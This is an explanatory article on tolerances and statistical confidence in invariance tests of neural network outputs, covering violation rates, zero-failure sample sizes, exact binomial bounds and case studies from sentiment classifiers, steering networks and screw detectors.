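# Tolerances and statistical confidence in invariance tests of neural network outputs

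## What an invariance test measures and what a pass can show

An invariance test checks whether a machine-learning model's output stays the same when a tester changes something in the input that should not matter. The tester copies an input, changes only the feature under test (such as a first name, or the weather in a photograph), runs the model on both versions and compares the results. The two versions are called a counterfactual pair. Much of the method's appeal is that the tester doesn't need to know the correct answers. Someone who cannot tell whether an applicant would repay a loan can still test whether the applicant's first name changes the decision. But because the test doesn't compare outputs with correct answers, a pass is no evidence of accuracy, and even a classifier that answers "no" to every input would pass.

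Almost any change to the input slightly changes a neural network's numerical output, so testers must decide how large a difference to tolerate. They must also decide how many pairs of original and changed inputs to test before a result with no failures counts as evidence of invariance.

### Two examples

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a programming language for statistical tests of language models, tested Qwen2-VL, a model that reads pictures as well as text, with questions about simulated road scenes. In one set of scenes, the question was whether a right turn was possible, and the road was clear for the turn, so the correct answer was always yes. With 200 samples for each condition, the model answered correctly 83.2% of the time at noon in clear weather and 6.0% of the time in hard rain. One wrong answer advised against the turn because visibility was poor, as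 a cautious driver might. The paper treats rain as irrelevant because the road was equally clear in both conditions, and the result is a failure of invariance only if one accepts that judgement.

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives a text example. Two prompts are identical except that one asks a language model to complete a sentence for a male engineer and the other for a female engineer. The paper's definition of a counterfactual set of prompts also requires that an unbiased model would answer each prompt exactly as it would answer the shared wording alone. This excludes questions such as "What steps should I take to prepare for becoming a parent?", where the answer may properly depend on who is asking. Whoever writes the prompts therefore has to decide which features are irrelevant, because the definition does not settle it. *Compared to What?*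 (2026) notes that using the standard benchmarks of demographic pairs means tacitly assuming that any difference in output comes from the changed attribute, but the difference may have another cause.

### Strict invariance

The simplest criterion allows no difference at all:

f(x) = f(x′) for every counterfactual pair (x, x′)

where f(x) is the model's output on input x. Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021), in *ML4ML*, state it by sorting inputs into groups whose members are alike except in one respect, such as rotation or brightness. A model is invariant if it gives the same output for any two members of the same group.

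A single pair with different outputs refutes the claim that a model is invariant, but agreeing pairs can't prove it unless every pair is tested, and there are far too many to run. For a model that accepts about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues put the number of possible prompts at roughly 10 to the power 10,000. Rare violations are also easy to miss. If one pair in a million violates invariance, a test of 10,000 random pairs will find no violations about 99% of the time.

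Mathematical proof is the alternative to sampling. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) separates statistical methods, which check whether a measured property reaches a threshold on some test data, from formal methods, which prove a property over a whole domain of inputs. Formal methods usually need approximations to handle large networks. Proof is even harder for large language models. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that existing proof tools lose precision as models grow and require access to a model's internals, which vendors of closed models do not give. In practice, testers can find violations of strict invariance in a large network but cannot prove that there are none.

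A single counterexample refutes strict invariance but doesn't show how often violations occur. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, make this point about software in general, using the example of an aircraft's terrain warning that sounds too late under one combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain. Finding the combination proves that the fault exists, but a certification authority also needs to know how often a fleet will meet those conditions, because a numerical safety requirement depends on that frequency. Since nearly every large network will violate strict invariance somewhere, a useful test has to replace the requirement of no difference with a statement about how large a difference matters and how often it occurs.

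### Three ways to relax the criterion

Bounded output change suits numerical outputs such as scores, prices or steering angles. The output may move, but by no more than a tolerance δ:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

Label stability ignores the score and looks at the decision. If g(x) is the label that the model assigns, for example "flag" when the score exceeds 0.5 and "ignore" otherwise, the criterion is

g(x) = g(x′)

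Distribution equivalence drops the comparison within pairs. It asks whether the outputs on all the originals, taken together, look like the outputs on all the copies:

D(P, P′) ≤ ε

Here P and P′ are the two distributions of outputs, D measures the distance between them, and ε is the equivalence margin, the largest difference that the tester has agreed in advance to treat as negligible. One common choice of D is the largest gap, across all possible cut-off scores, between the share of originals that score at or below the cut-off and the share of copies that do.

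These criteria can disagree completely. The table below shows invented scores from three message filters, which flag any message scoring above 0.5. To keep the table small, all three filters give the same scores to the six original messages. The tolerance is 0.05 and the equivalence margin is 0.10.

| Message | Original score | Copy, filter A | Copy, filter B | Copy, filter C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
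| 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Largest change in score | | 0.03 (pass) | 0.30 (fail) | 0.80 (fail) |
| Changed labels | | 1 (fail) | 0 (pass) | 6 (fail) |
| Largest gap between distributions | | 0.17 (fail) | 0.33 (fail) | 0.00 (pass) |

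Filter A moves every score by only 0.03, but that pushes message 3 across the decision threshold. Filter B shifts some scores by ten times as much without changing any decision. Filter C reverses every decision, yet its scores on the copies are the same six numbers as on the originals in a different order, so comparing the two distributions shows no difference.

Filter C is an extreme case, but real tests can also miss changes in individual answers. The driving test above compared separate samples of clear and rainy scenes, not matched pairs. This hardly matters for the right turn. With one fixed correct answer and accuracies of 83.2% and 6.0%, the answer must change on at least 77% of scenes if each scene is rendered in both kinds of weather. But the researchers also asked whether a building blocked the route, and there Qwen2-VL's accuracy was between 76% and 88% in clear weather and between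 81% and 91% in rain. Accuracies that close are compatible with almost no changed answers or with changed answers on about three scenes in ten, so a tester who cares about individual cases needs matched pairs.

### The violation rate

Bounded output change and label stability both give a yes-or-no verdict on each pair, so testers can count. The violation rate p is the probability that a pair drawn at random from a stated population breaks the criterion:

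p = Pr( |f(x) − f(x′)| > δ )

or, for labels, p = Pr( g(x) ≠ g(x′) ), in which case it is usual to speak of a flip rate. Chaudhary and colleagues certify the complement of such a rate for language models: the probability that a bias detector finds nothing wrong in the answers to a randomly drawn set of counterfactual prompts. Distribution equivalence gives no verdict on a single pair and has no violation rate. It needs its own statistical tests, and the formulas that follow do not apply to it.

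A single rate can hide differences between networks. Liao and colleagues compared twelve image classifiers with almost the same score on a standard measure of rotation invariance, which counts an image only if the prediction holds under every rotation in the set. Plots showed quite different changes in the networks' outputs and internal signals as the angle changed, with abrupt jumps in some and a lopsided response in others. When the researchers labeled each network as invariant or not, the split was seven to five. Testers who rely on one number should at least look at which pairs failed.

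If a tester draws n pairs independently and the true violation rate is p, the number of violations X follows the binomial distribution, the same one that describes heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

Pr(X = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

### How many clean pairs a pass requires

The strictest plan is the zero-failure test, which a model passes only if none of n pairs shows a violation. If the model's violation rate is p, each pair is free of violations with probability 1 − p, so the model passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as p rises. So if p is the highest rate the tester will permit, any model with a higher rate passes with probability less than (1 − p)ⁿ.

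The tester wants that chance to be no more than 1 − C, where C is the confidence level, for example 0.95. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, use the same formula to plan tests of software that estimates a shopper's age.

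| Permitted violation rate | Pairs at 95% confidence | Pairs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more pairs, while each tenfold cut in the permitted rate takes ten times as many. The permitted rate has to be chosen on grounds other than statistics, which in safety work often means a hazard target.

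At 95% confidence, n is roughly 3/p for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. If n pairs show no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, gives the example of a tester who wants to bound a rate at 0.001 and must therefore run 3,000 trials and see no events. He also checks the practice of reporting 1/(n + 1), which assumes that the first failure would have come on the next trial, and finds that it carries only about 63% confidence as an upper bound.

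The confidence level describes the test procedure, not the model. Fewer than one in twenty models with a violation rate above 1% will pass a test on 299 random pairs. This does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being acceptable, because that chance also depends on the proportion of submitted models that are bad. Repeating the test also weakens the guarantee. If a model's violation rate is exactly 1% and its developer keeps testing it on fresh sets of 299 pairs, it has a more than 50% chance of passing at least once within 14 attempts. If the developer reports only the passing attempt, readers cannot tell that earlier attempts failed.

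### When the test finds some violations

A test that finds violations can still support a bound, only a weaker one. The standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which statisticians call exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly and not a bell-curve approximation. Suppose x of n pairs violate the criterion. The tester considers each possible violation rate and asks how probable it would be, at that rate, to see x violations or fewer. Rates that make so good a result very improbable drop out. The upper bound p_U is the rate at which the probability has fallen to 1 − C:

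Pr(X ≤ x, if the true rate is p_U) = 1 − C

When x = 0, the left side is (1 − p_U)ⁿ, and the equation reduces to the zero-failure formula. *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023) notes that most other values of x have no such simple solution. Software can still solve the equation immediately. Scholz shows that p_U is the C-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, which R computes with `qbeta(C, x + 1, n - x)`.

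His worked case has 12 events in 1,600 trials, which gives an observed rate of 0.75% and a 95% upper bound of 1.21%. If these events were invariance violations and the permitted rate were 1%, the model would not pass, even though fewer than 1% of the tested pairs failed. The result would not show that the model is unacceptable either, because the corresponding 95% lower bound is only about 0.43%. A larger test would be needed to determine whether the true violation rate is within the limit.

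The bell-curve approximation in many textbooks is a poor substitute for the exact method here. Its margin around the observed rate is proportional to √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate and n is the sample size. With no violations, that margin shrinks to zero, as though the tester had proved perfect invariance. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends the exact method when failures are few or samples are small. The exact method is cautious, in that its true confidence is never below the stated level and is often above it. Scholz accepts this excess for rare and harmful events and considers it a bonus.

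### False passes and false alarms

A test can produce a false pass, accepting a model whose true violation rate is above the permitted rate, or a false alarm, rejecting a model whose true rate is within it. The zero-failure formula uses the confidence level to limit the chance of a false pass, but it does not control the chance of a false alarm.

False passes and false alarms usually harm different people. In the age-estimation work of Ivrissimtzis and colleagues, a regulator worries about minors whom the software takes for adults, while a shop worries about adults whom staff must check by hand. In an invariance test, a false pass harms the public, while a false alarm first affects the developer, who may delay or retrain a model that was good enough. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, calls the balance between accepting good products and rejecting inferior ones the essential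 decision in performance testing.

The false alarm rate depends on the model's true violation rate, so a tester can calculate it only by assuming a value for the true rate. *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing Attribute and Variables Demonstration Test Planning* (2023) makes the same point about fatigue tests of valve parts. It also shows that demonstrating 90% reliability at 95% confidence takes 46 units if one fracture is permitted, compared with 29 under the zero-failure formula. For invariance tests, the binomial distribution gives the equivalent trade-off between permitted failures and sample size. Each plan in the next table limits the chance of a false pass to 5% for a permitted violation rate of 1%.

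| Violations allowed | Pairs needed | False alarms if the true rate is 0.1% | False alarms if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% | 68% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% | 61% |

A model with a tenth of the permitted violation rate fails the zero-failure test about one time in four. A model with half the permitted rate fails more often than not, and allowing two violations barely helps. Failing the zero-failure test is therefore weak evidence against a model. A single violation in 299 pairs is compatible with a true rate of either 1.6% or 0.02%. Developers who want a reasonable chance of passing need either a model far below the permitted rate or a much larger test. Testing many attributes separately increases the chance of a false alarm, since each test can produce one.

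The tester has to fix the number of pairs and the number of allowed violations before the test. Adding pairs after a violation and switching to the next row of the table breaks the guarantee. Suppose a tester accepts a model if 299 pairs produce no violations, but after exactly one violation extends the run to 473 pairs and accepts the model if no more appear. A model with a violation rate at the 1% limit will then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass.

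The tolerance should also be fixed before the test. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set their age threshold afterwards, just above the highest age that the software gave to any minor, and they warn that doing so could lead to optimistic assessments. A single outlier can also determine the threshold. In their simulation, one outlier among 600 minors raised it to 26.9 years, compared with 25.1 for a separate sample of 1,500. The equivalent in an invariance test would be to widen the tolerance to cover the largest observed change, so that no model could fail. The largest change is still worth reporting. With 299 independent pairs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of changes in the population are no larger, but this doesn't establish whether a change of that size is acceptable.

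### Independence and the population

One of the two assumptions behind all these numbers is that the pairs are independent, meaning that a violation in one does not change the probability of a violation in another. Pairs built from the same sentence template or the same scene tend to fail together, as tests of sentiment classifiers show, and they then provide less evidence than the formulas imply.

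The pairs must also come from the population about which the tester makes the claim. Some pairs are much more likely than others to produce a violation, but if the tester picks each pair at random from the whole population, each pick has the same overall chance p of producing one, and the binomial model holds. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues instead fixed the number of test subjects at each age from 12 to 17. A 17-year-old is easier to mistake for an adult than a 12-year-old, so the chance of failure differed between subjects, and the researchers present their sample sizes only as a rule of thumb.

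Ray and Thakkar give an example of how much a failure rate can depend on the input population. A small safety monitor has a fault that can occur only when an input value is 50 or more. Small values are far more common in the assumed pattern of use, and only 0.57% of inputs reach 50. Even if all of those inputs triggered the fault, the failure rate would be 0.57%, within a permitted 1%, and a test of 299 random inputs would include none of them about 18% of the time. If the same monitor were installed unchanged at a site where most values exceed 50, it could fail on most inputs. The earlier pass would still be correct for the assumed pattern of use, but it would not show how often the monitor fails at the new site.

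The population in an invariance test consists of the original inputs and the changes the tester makes to them. A test with no failures on 3,000 job applications, using names from a list of twenty, supports a claim about applications of that kind and those twenty names. ISO/IEC ask for test data that span the input conditions of the intended application, but acknowledge that there is no general method for judging whether a dataset does so. The decision often rests on human judgement, which the confidence level does not account for.

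## Sentiment classifiers: when a changed label counts as a failure

A sentiment classifier reads a short text and labels it positive, neutral or negative. If a customer praises an airline, the label should stay the same whether the flight went to Denver or San Jose. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned such expectations into a testing method and software package called CheckList. They ran it on commercial services in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. Those services have changed since, so the failure rates are out of date. Anyone who tests a classifier still has to make the choices behind those rates, and course slides from Carnegie Mellon University still covered the method in 2025.

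### How CheckList built its tests

CheckList combines invariance tests with two other types. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels, such as "The company is Australian", which is neutral. A directional test makes an edit that should push the score one way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

For the invariance tests, Ribeiro and colleagues automatically edited unlabeled tweets addressed to airlines. One edit changed "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet about where JetBlue should fly first. Another changed "Sharon" to "Erin" in a tweet thanking a staff member. The researchers tested Microsoft's Text Analytics, Google Cloud's Natural Language and Amazon's Comprehend, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to classify sentiment in film reviews. The table gives the percentage of test cases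 that each model failed.

| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a location | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Swap a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Swap two neighboring characters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Replace a neutral word | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Add a random web address or user name | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |

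### Label boundaries and the 0.1 margin

BERT and RoBERTa were trained on only two labels, positive and negative. To get a third, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a text as neutral if the model's probability of positive sentiment was between 1/3 and 2/3, which created two boundaries. As with the message filters in the earlier example, a test that checked only whether the label changed would count a tiny change in probability across a boundary as a failure and ignore a large change within the neutral range.

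CheckList used a more lenient rule, which the paper states in a footnote. A model fails an invariance test only if its label changes and its probability also moves by more than 0.1:

g(x) ≠ g(x′) and |f(x) − f(x′)| > 0.1

The next table applies this rule to some invented scores, next to label stability and a bounded output change with a tolerance of 0.1.

| Probability of positive | Labels | Label stability | Bounded change | CheckList |
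|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 → 0.67 | neutral → positive | fail | pass | pass |
| 0.35 → 0.65 | neutral → neutral | pass | fail | pass |
| 0.70 → 0.99 | positive → positive | pass | fail | pass |
| 0.60 → 0.72 | neutral → positive | fail | fail | fail |

A change passes the combined rule if it would pass either of the other two criteria. CheckList's published rates are therefore lower limits on how often the labels changed. The rule also has its own sharp cutoff, since a text that moves from 0.60 to 0.69 passes and one that moves to 0.71 fails. Ribeiro and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.1.

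The number of label changes that fall within the margin depends on how many scores lie near a boundary. BERT probably had few such scores. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) reports an average confidence of 0.97 on CheckList's sentiment tests for a BERT model trained on the same film reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues' own BERT failed 94.6% of the tests on plainly neutral sentences, so its scores seldom fell in the neutral band. Such a model effectively has two labels, and most of its label changes must be jumps from one end of the scale to the other. A service that uses all three labels has more chances to change its label. Some of the gap between the research models and the commercial services may come from this difference rather than from how well each one ignores place names.

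The directional tests use only the margin, not labels. When the researchers added a negative phrase to a tweet, a model failed if its sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. Without the margin, a rise of 0.001 would have counted as a failure. Google's service failed 34.6% of these cases, and BERT failed none.

Anyone who reuses the package should set the margin deliberately and report it. In the documentation of the released *CheckList* code, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues write the 0.1 margin explicitly into their sample directional test but specify none in their sample invariance test. A reader who copies the invariance test could easily overlook that it needs one.

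Another way to deal with boundaries is to withhold a firm label near them. tidymodels' *Equivocal zones*, the documentation of a package for the statistical language R, describes a buffer around the threshold, so that a prediction of 52% yes and 48% no counts as unsure. If the buffer runs from 0.45 to 0.55 and the tester counts only changes between a firm yes and a firm no, every counted change in probability is larger than 0.1. But the tester still has to decide whether a change from a firm yes to unsure is a failure. If it is, the boundary problem returns at the edges of the buffer.

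### Which differences between models the data support

The failure rates are estimates from samples, apparently of 500 cases each for the location, character, neutral-word and web-address tests. The released file of sentiment texts is named `tests_n500`, and all twenty published rates for these tests correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 500. The name-swap rates do not, since 15.1% of 500 would be 75.5 cases. That test must have used a different number of cases, probably fewer, because many tweets mention nobody by name.

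For the location test, the exact binomial method gives these two-sided 95% intervals:

| Model | Failures out of 500 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 104 | 20.8% | 17.3% to 24.6% |
| Amazon | 74 | 14.8% | 11.8% to 18.2% |
| BERT | 38 | 7.6% | 5.4% to 10.3% |
| Microsoft | 35 | 7.0% | 4.9% to 9.6% |
| RoBERTa | 32 | 6.4% | 4.4% to 8.9% |

Google's service clearly failed more often than Microsoft's. The intervals for Microsoft, BERT and RoBERTa overlap almost entirely, so the published rates don't justify ranking the three. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that BERT and RoBERTa, the two research models, did better than all the commercial ones on almost every test that did not depend on predicting "neutral". The location test doesn't support this claim for Microsoft, whose failure rate lies between those of BERT and RoBERTa.

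The difference between Google and Amazon is less clear. Their intervals overlap slightly, but models whose intervals overlap can still have different failure rates. Because both services labeled the same tweets, it is better to compare them only on the tweets where one failed and the other did not. The number of such tweets can't be worked out from the published rates. A difference is hardest to detect if no tweet caused both services to fail, in which case Google alone failed on 104 and Amazon alone on 74. If the two were equally prone to failure, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time, and any shared failures would lower that percentage. This is reasonable evidence of a difference for someone who set out to compare these two services, but weaker evidence for someone who picked this pair after looking through all ten possible pairs of models. The code release includes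 every model's stored predictions, so a reader can count the shared failures and make this comparison directly.

A failure rate also describes only the trained network that was tested, even if another network has the same design and training data. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021), in *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, rebuilt CheckList's tests on film reviews and trained ten copies of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, that differed only in their random starting point. They set aside one copy that performed unusually badly. The other nine had similar failure rates on most tests but tended to fail on different texts. They agreed on which name swaps changed the label at a level of −0.09, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Retraining a model can therefore change which customers are affected even if the failure rate stays about the same.

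### Many edits of one text

The intervals above count each tweet once, however many edited copies the testers made of it. Luz de Araujo and Roth write the rule out formally. A test case consists of an original and all its copies, and it fails if any copy gets a different label from the original. (Their version leaves out the 0.1 margin.)

The failure rate for cases can therefore exceed the violation rate for pairs. If each original has m copies and a share p of all pairs violates the criterion, the share of failed cases is between p and m × p. Khurana and colleagues' name test had 147 reviews and 1,617 texts in total, or ten copies per review and 1,470 pairs. Suppose 1% of those pairs changed label. About 9.6% of the reviews would fail if the changes were independent, but only 1% would if the changes were all in the same few reviews. Case failure rates can't be compared between tests with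 different numbers of copies per original.

Counting pairs avoids that difficulty, but pairs from one text tend to fail together. A review that the model scores at 0.65 may cross the boundary when many different names are substituted, while a review scored at 0.99 may never cross it. Templates have the same effect. Ribeiro and colleagues generated many of their minimum functionality tests by filling the gaps in sentences such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." with every combination of words. If a model misclassifies such a sentence because of its construction, it will do so with "food", "flight" and "service" alike. In one group of these tests, a negation at the end of the sentence reversed a negative opinion, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The three commercial services failed 90% to 100% of these cases, and RoBERTa failed 7%. Rates so close to the extremes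 suggest that the sentences mostly repeated one observation about each model.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. Suppose there are k base texts with m edited copies each, and let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two pairs that share a base text. If v is the variance of a single outcome, the number of violations in one group of m pairs has variance

m·v + m(m − 1)·r·v = m·v·[1 + (m − 1)r]

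With independent pairs the variance would be m·v. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of pairs by it gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = k·m / [1 + (m − 1)r]

With 50 base texts, 200 edits of each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.2 = 40.8, so the 10,000 pairs carry about as much information as 245 independent ones. More edits per text would hardly help, because the effective size can't exceed k/r, which here is 50/0.2 = 250. Using 100 texts with 100 edits each would keep the total at 10,000 pairs but raise the effective size to about 481.

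The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. A tester can estimate r from the results if there are enough violations to show whether they cluster. A passed zero-failure test has no violations, so its data contain no information about r, and the upper bound on the violation rate depends on the r the tester assumes. With no violations in the 10,000 pairs, the 95% upper bound is 0.03% if the pairs are independent and roughly 1.2% if r is 0.2. If r is 1, each base text counts only once, and the bound is 5.8%. A cautious tester who has no estimate of r from earlier tests should use the 5.8% bound or collect more base texts.

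### Default pass marks

CheckList reports failure rates without a pass mark, so people decide whether a rate is acceptable. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' user studies, participants rated the failures they found from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (a bug that no model in production should have). Software that runs tests automatically needs a numerical threshold. Giskard's *Metamorphic tests*, part of the documentation for a Python testing library, gives a default of 0.5 for its invariance test, which means a classifier passes if more than half of the rows in the dataset keep their label after the edit. In the documentation's example, a test switches gender from male to female and passes when more than 50% of the men have unchanged outputs.

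All five models in the CheckList study would pass at that setting, even Amazon's service on the web-address test, where it failed 24.8% of cases. A program that ignores its input and labels texts at random, positive 60% of the time and negative 40%, would almost certainly pass too on a large enough dataset, because two of its answers agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

When a model fails at the default threshold of 0.5, either the model is badly broken or the edit has damaged the text. An automatic check that catches these problems is worth running each time a developer changes the code. But a pass at 0.5 doesn't justify any claim that a model treats men and women alike. That claim needs a stricter threshold, which someone has to choose by considering how a changed label would affect the person concerned.

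Even with a strict threshold, the test does not account for sampling error, because it compares the observed share with the threshold regardless of the number of rows. At the default, six unchanged rows out of ten are enough to pass. If a tester raises the threshold to 0.99 and runs 500 independent rows, the model can pass with four changed labels. The 95% upper bound on its flip rate is then about 1.8%, nearly twice the 1% that the threshold seems to allow.

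A model can also pass a published set of tests because its developer trained it on similar ones. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained a sentiment model on part of the CheckList suite and scored it on a combination of film-review accuracy and pass rate. The score rose from 72.9 to 90.3 when the remaining tests were of the same kinds as those used in training. When the researchers left each of the three test types out of training in turn and tested the model on that type, the score was 66.0, lower than the original 72.9.

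For models that predict a number, Giskard counts a change as a violation when it exceeds 10% of the original prediction. This threshold fails for quantities that are often close to zero, though it may be a sensible starting point for house prices. For example, a change in steering angle from 0.1 to 0.2 degrees would count as a violation because it is a 100% increase, even though the car would barely turn.

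## Steering and object detection: how far a continuous output may move

A steering network outputs an angle, not a label, so its invariance test needs a tolerance in degrees. Testers have based such tolerances on the model's usual error, on expert judgement and, less often, on how far the machine can physically stray before it causes harm.

### Tolerance from the model's own error

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of this kind. It used three steering networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed second, third and sixth in a competition run by the online school Udacity. Each network predicts the angle of a car's front wheels from dashboard camera images, on a scale where −1 and +1 stand for 25 degrees to either side. The researchers added fog, rain or blur to the images, changed the brightness, or shifted and rotated the view.

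Because a car can safely steer at slightly different angles on the same stretch of road, Tian and colleagues allowed some deviation:

(h − f(x′))² ≤ λ · MSE

Here f(x′) is the predicted angle for the edited image, and h is the human driver's steering angle when the camera recorded the original. MSE is the network's mean squared error, the average of (h − f(x))² over the unedited images. The tester chooses the multiplier λ. With λ = 4, a prediction may differ from h by up to twice the network's root-mean-square error, because the rule compares squares.

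The rule measures the distance from the human's steering angle rather than from the network's prediction on the original image, so it mixes accuracy with invariance. Suppose the human steered straight ahead and the tolerance is 5 degrees. A network that steers 4 degrees left in clear weather and 4 degrees right in rain passes, although its output moved by 8 degrees. If it steers 6 degrees left both times, it fails, although the rain did not change its output. *DeepRoad* (2018), a later study of weather changes, compares the network's two predictions and allows them to differ by up to a fixed amount. This criterion, bounded output change, is the better choice for testing invariance.

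### How the error count depends on λ

Tian and colleagues describe λ as configurable and do not derive a value for it. They report the number of errors across all three networks for each λ from 1 to 10. The table shows four of these settings. "Combined edits" are images that a search program built by stacking several edits.

| λ | Fog | Rain | Combined edits | Simple edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
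| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 23,391 |
| 2 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 | 6,778 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 330 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3 |

(The paper's text swaps the fog and rain totals for λ = 5, but its tables agree on the figures above.)

Raising λ from 1 to 10 removes 99% of the rain errors but only 69% of the fog errors. The fog result is fairly solid because thousands of predictions were wrong by more than even the loosest setting allows, but how serious the rain problem looks depends almost entirely on λ.

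For their main results the researchers used λ = 5, which gave 6,339 errors. They checked these by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, harmless. This suggests that the value was not too strict. It could still have been too loose, because they did not look for dangerous predictions among the images that passed. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) proves that this trade-off is unavoidable in its setting, because tightening a tolerance lets fewer faults through but flags more correct programs.

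The simple edits also had to pass a filter, which kept an edit only if the network's mean squared error on the edited images stayed close to its error on the originals (within 0.03 for the figures above). The researchers wanted to exclude edits such as large rotations, which can change the correct steering angle. But the filter also discards harmless edits that a network consistently handles badly, which a tester would especially want to know about.

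### Less accurate models get looser tolerances

The tolerance is a multiple of the network's own error, so a less accurate network has a larger tolerance. The next table converts the published errors into degrees for λ = 5.

| Network | Mean squared error | Tolerance | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.05 | 12.5° | 4,854 |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 13.7° | 1,092 |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 17.7° | 393 |

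Epoch was the least accurate of the three networks and had the fewest reported errors. Its looser tolerance can't explain the whole gap, since 4,112 of Rambo's errors came from fog alone and Rambo may handle fog poorly. The published counts don't allow a fair comparison, which would need the same tolerance for all three networks.

The rule can also penalize improvement. When the researchers retrained Epoch with foggy and rainy images, its error on the original images fell from 0.10 to 0.09. At λ = 5, this tightens the tolerance from 17.7 to 16.8 degrees, so a prediction 17 degrees off would pass before retraining and fail afterward.

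Even the conversion to degrees is uncertain. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) used the same driving data in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* but found no documentation of its units, so they adopted DeepTest's 25-degree scale. They also list Chauffeur's published error as a *root* mean squared error of 0.058, whereas DeepTest lists a mean squared error of 0.06. If 0.058 is the correct figure and is a root mean squared error, Chauffeur's tolerance was about 3 degrees, not 14.

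A system's normal variation is more useful as a lower limit on the tolerance. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reports 412 simulated tests whose results differed by more than the alarm threshold of 0.2. The researchers ran each again and took the median of three runs, which fell below the threshold for 53 of the tests (12.9%). Randomness in the simulation had caused those alarms. Rerunning only the alarms removes spurious ones but does not catch real violations that happened to fall just under the threshold the first time.

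### Graded thresholds for a laptop-refurbishing robot

The Danish Technological Institute is developing robots that take old laptops apart so that their parts can be replaced. A detection network finds the screws. For each object it detects, it outputs a bounding box, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) tested three of these detectors by adding small, soft-edged patches of color to photographs. A search algorithm chose the patches to disrupt the detectors' output as much as possible while changing the photographs as little as possible.

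Between 10% and 26% of the edited images made a detector fail outright, for example by missing a screw or mislabeling it. The researchers then measured how much confidence and overlap changed on the remaining images. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted box and the hand-drawn correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

They graded each change as minor (up to 0.01), small (up to 0.05), moderate (up to 0.10) or large (above 0.10), and counted only moderate and large changes as violations.

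| Detector's training images | Edited images without outright failure | Confidence violations | Position violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 97,520 | 17,333 (17.8%) | 10,212 (10.5%) |
| Screws and other objects | 122,712 | 12,001 (9.8%) | 21,528 (17.5%) |
| Extended with screw fixtures | 25,459 | 234 (0.9%) | 6 (0.02%) |

Isaku and colleagues write that the right threshold depends on the context and that domain experts should set it, more strictly where safety is at stake. They report no experiment that links a change of 0.05 to a robot missing a screw. Papers commonly omit such experiments. *Metamorphic Testing of Learned Spatial Surrogates for Transit Accessibility* (2026) describes its thresholds as "operational conventions, not physical constants".

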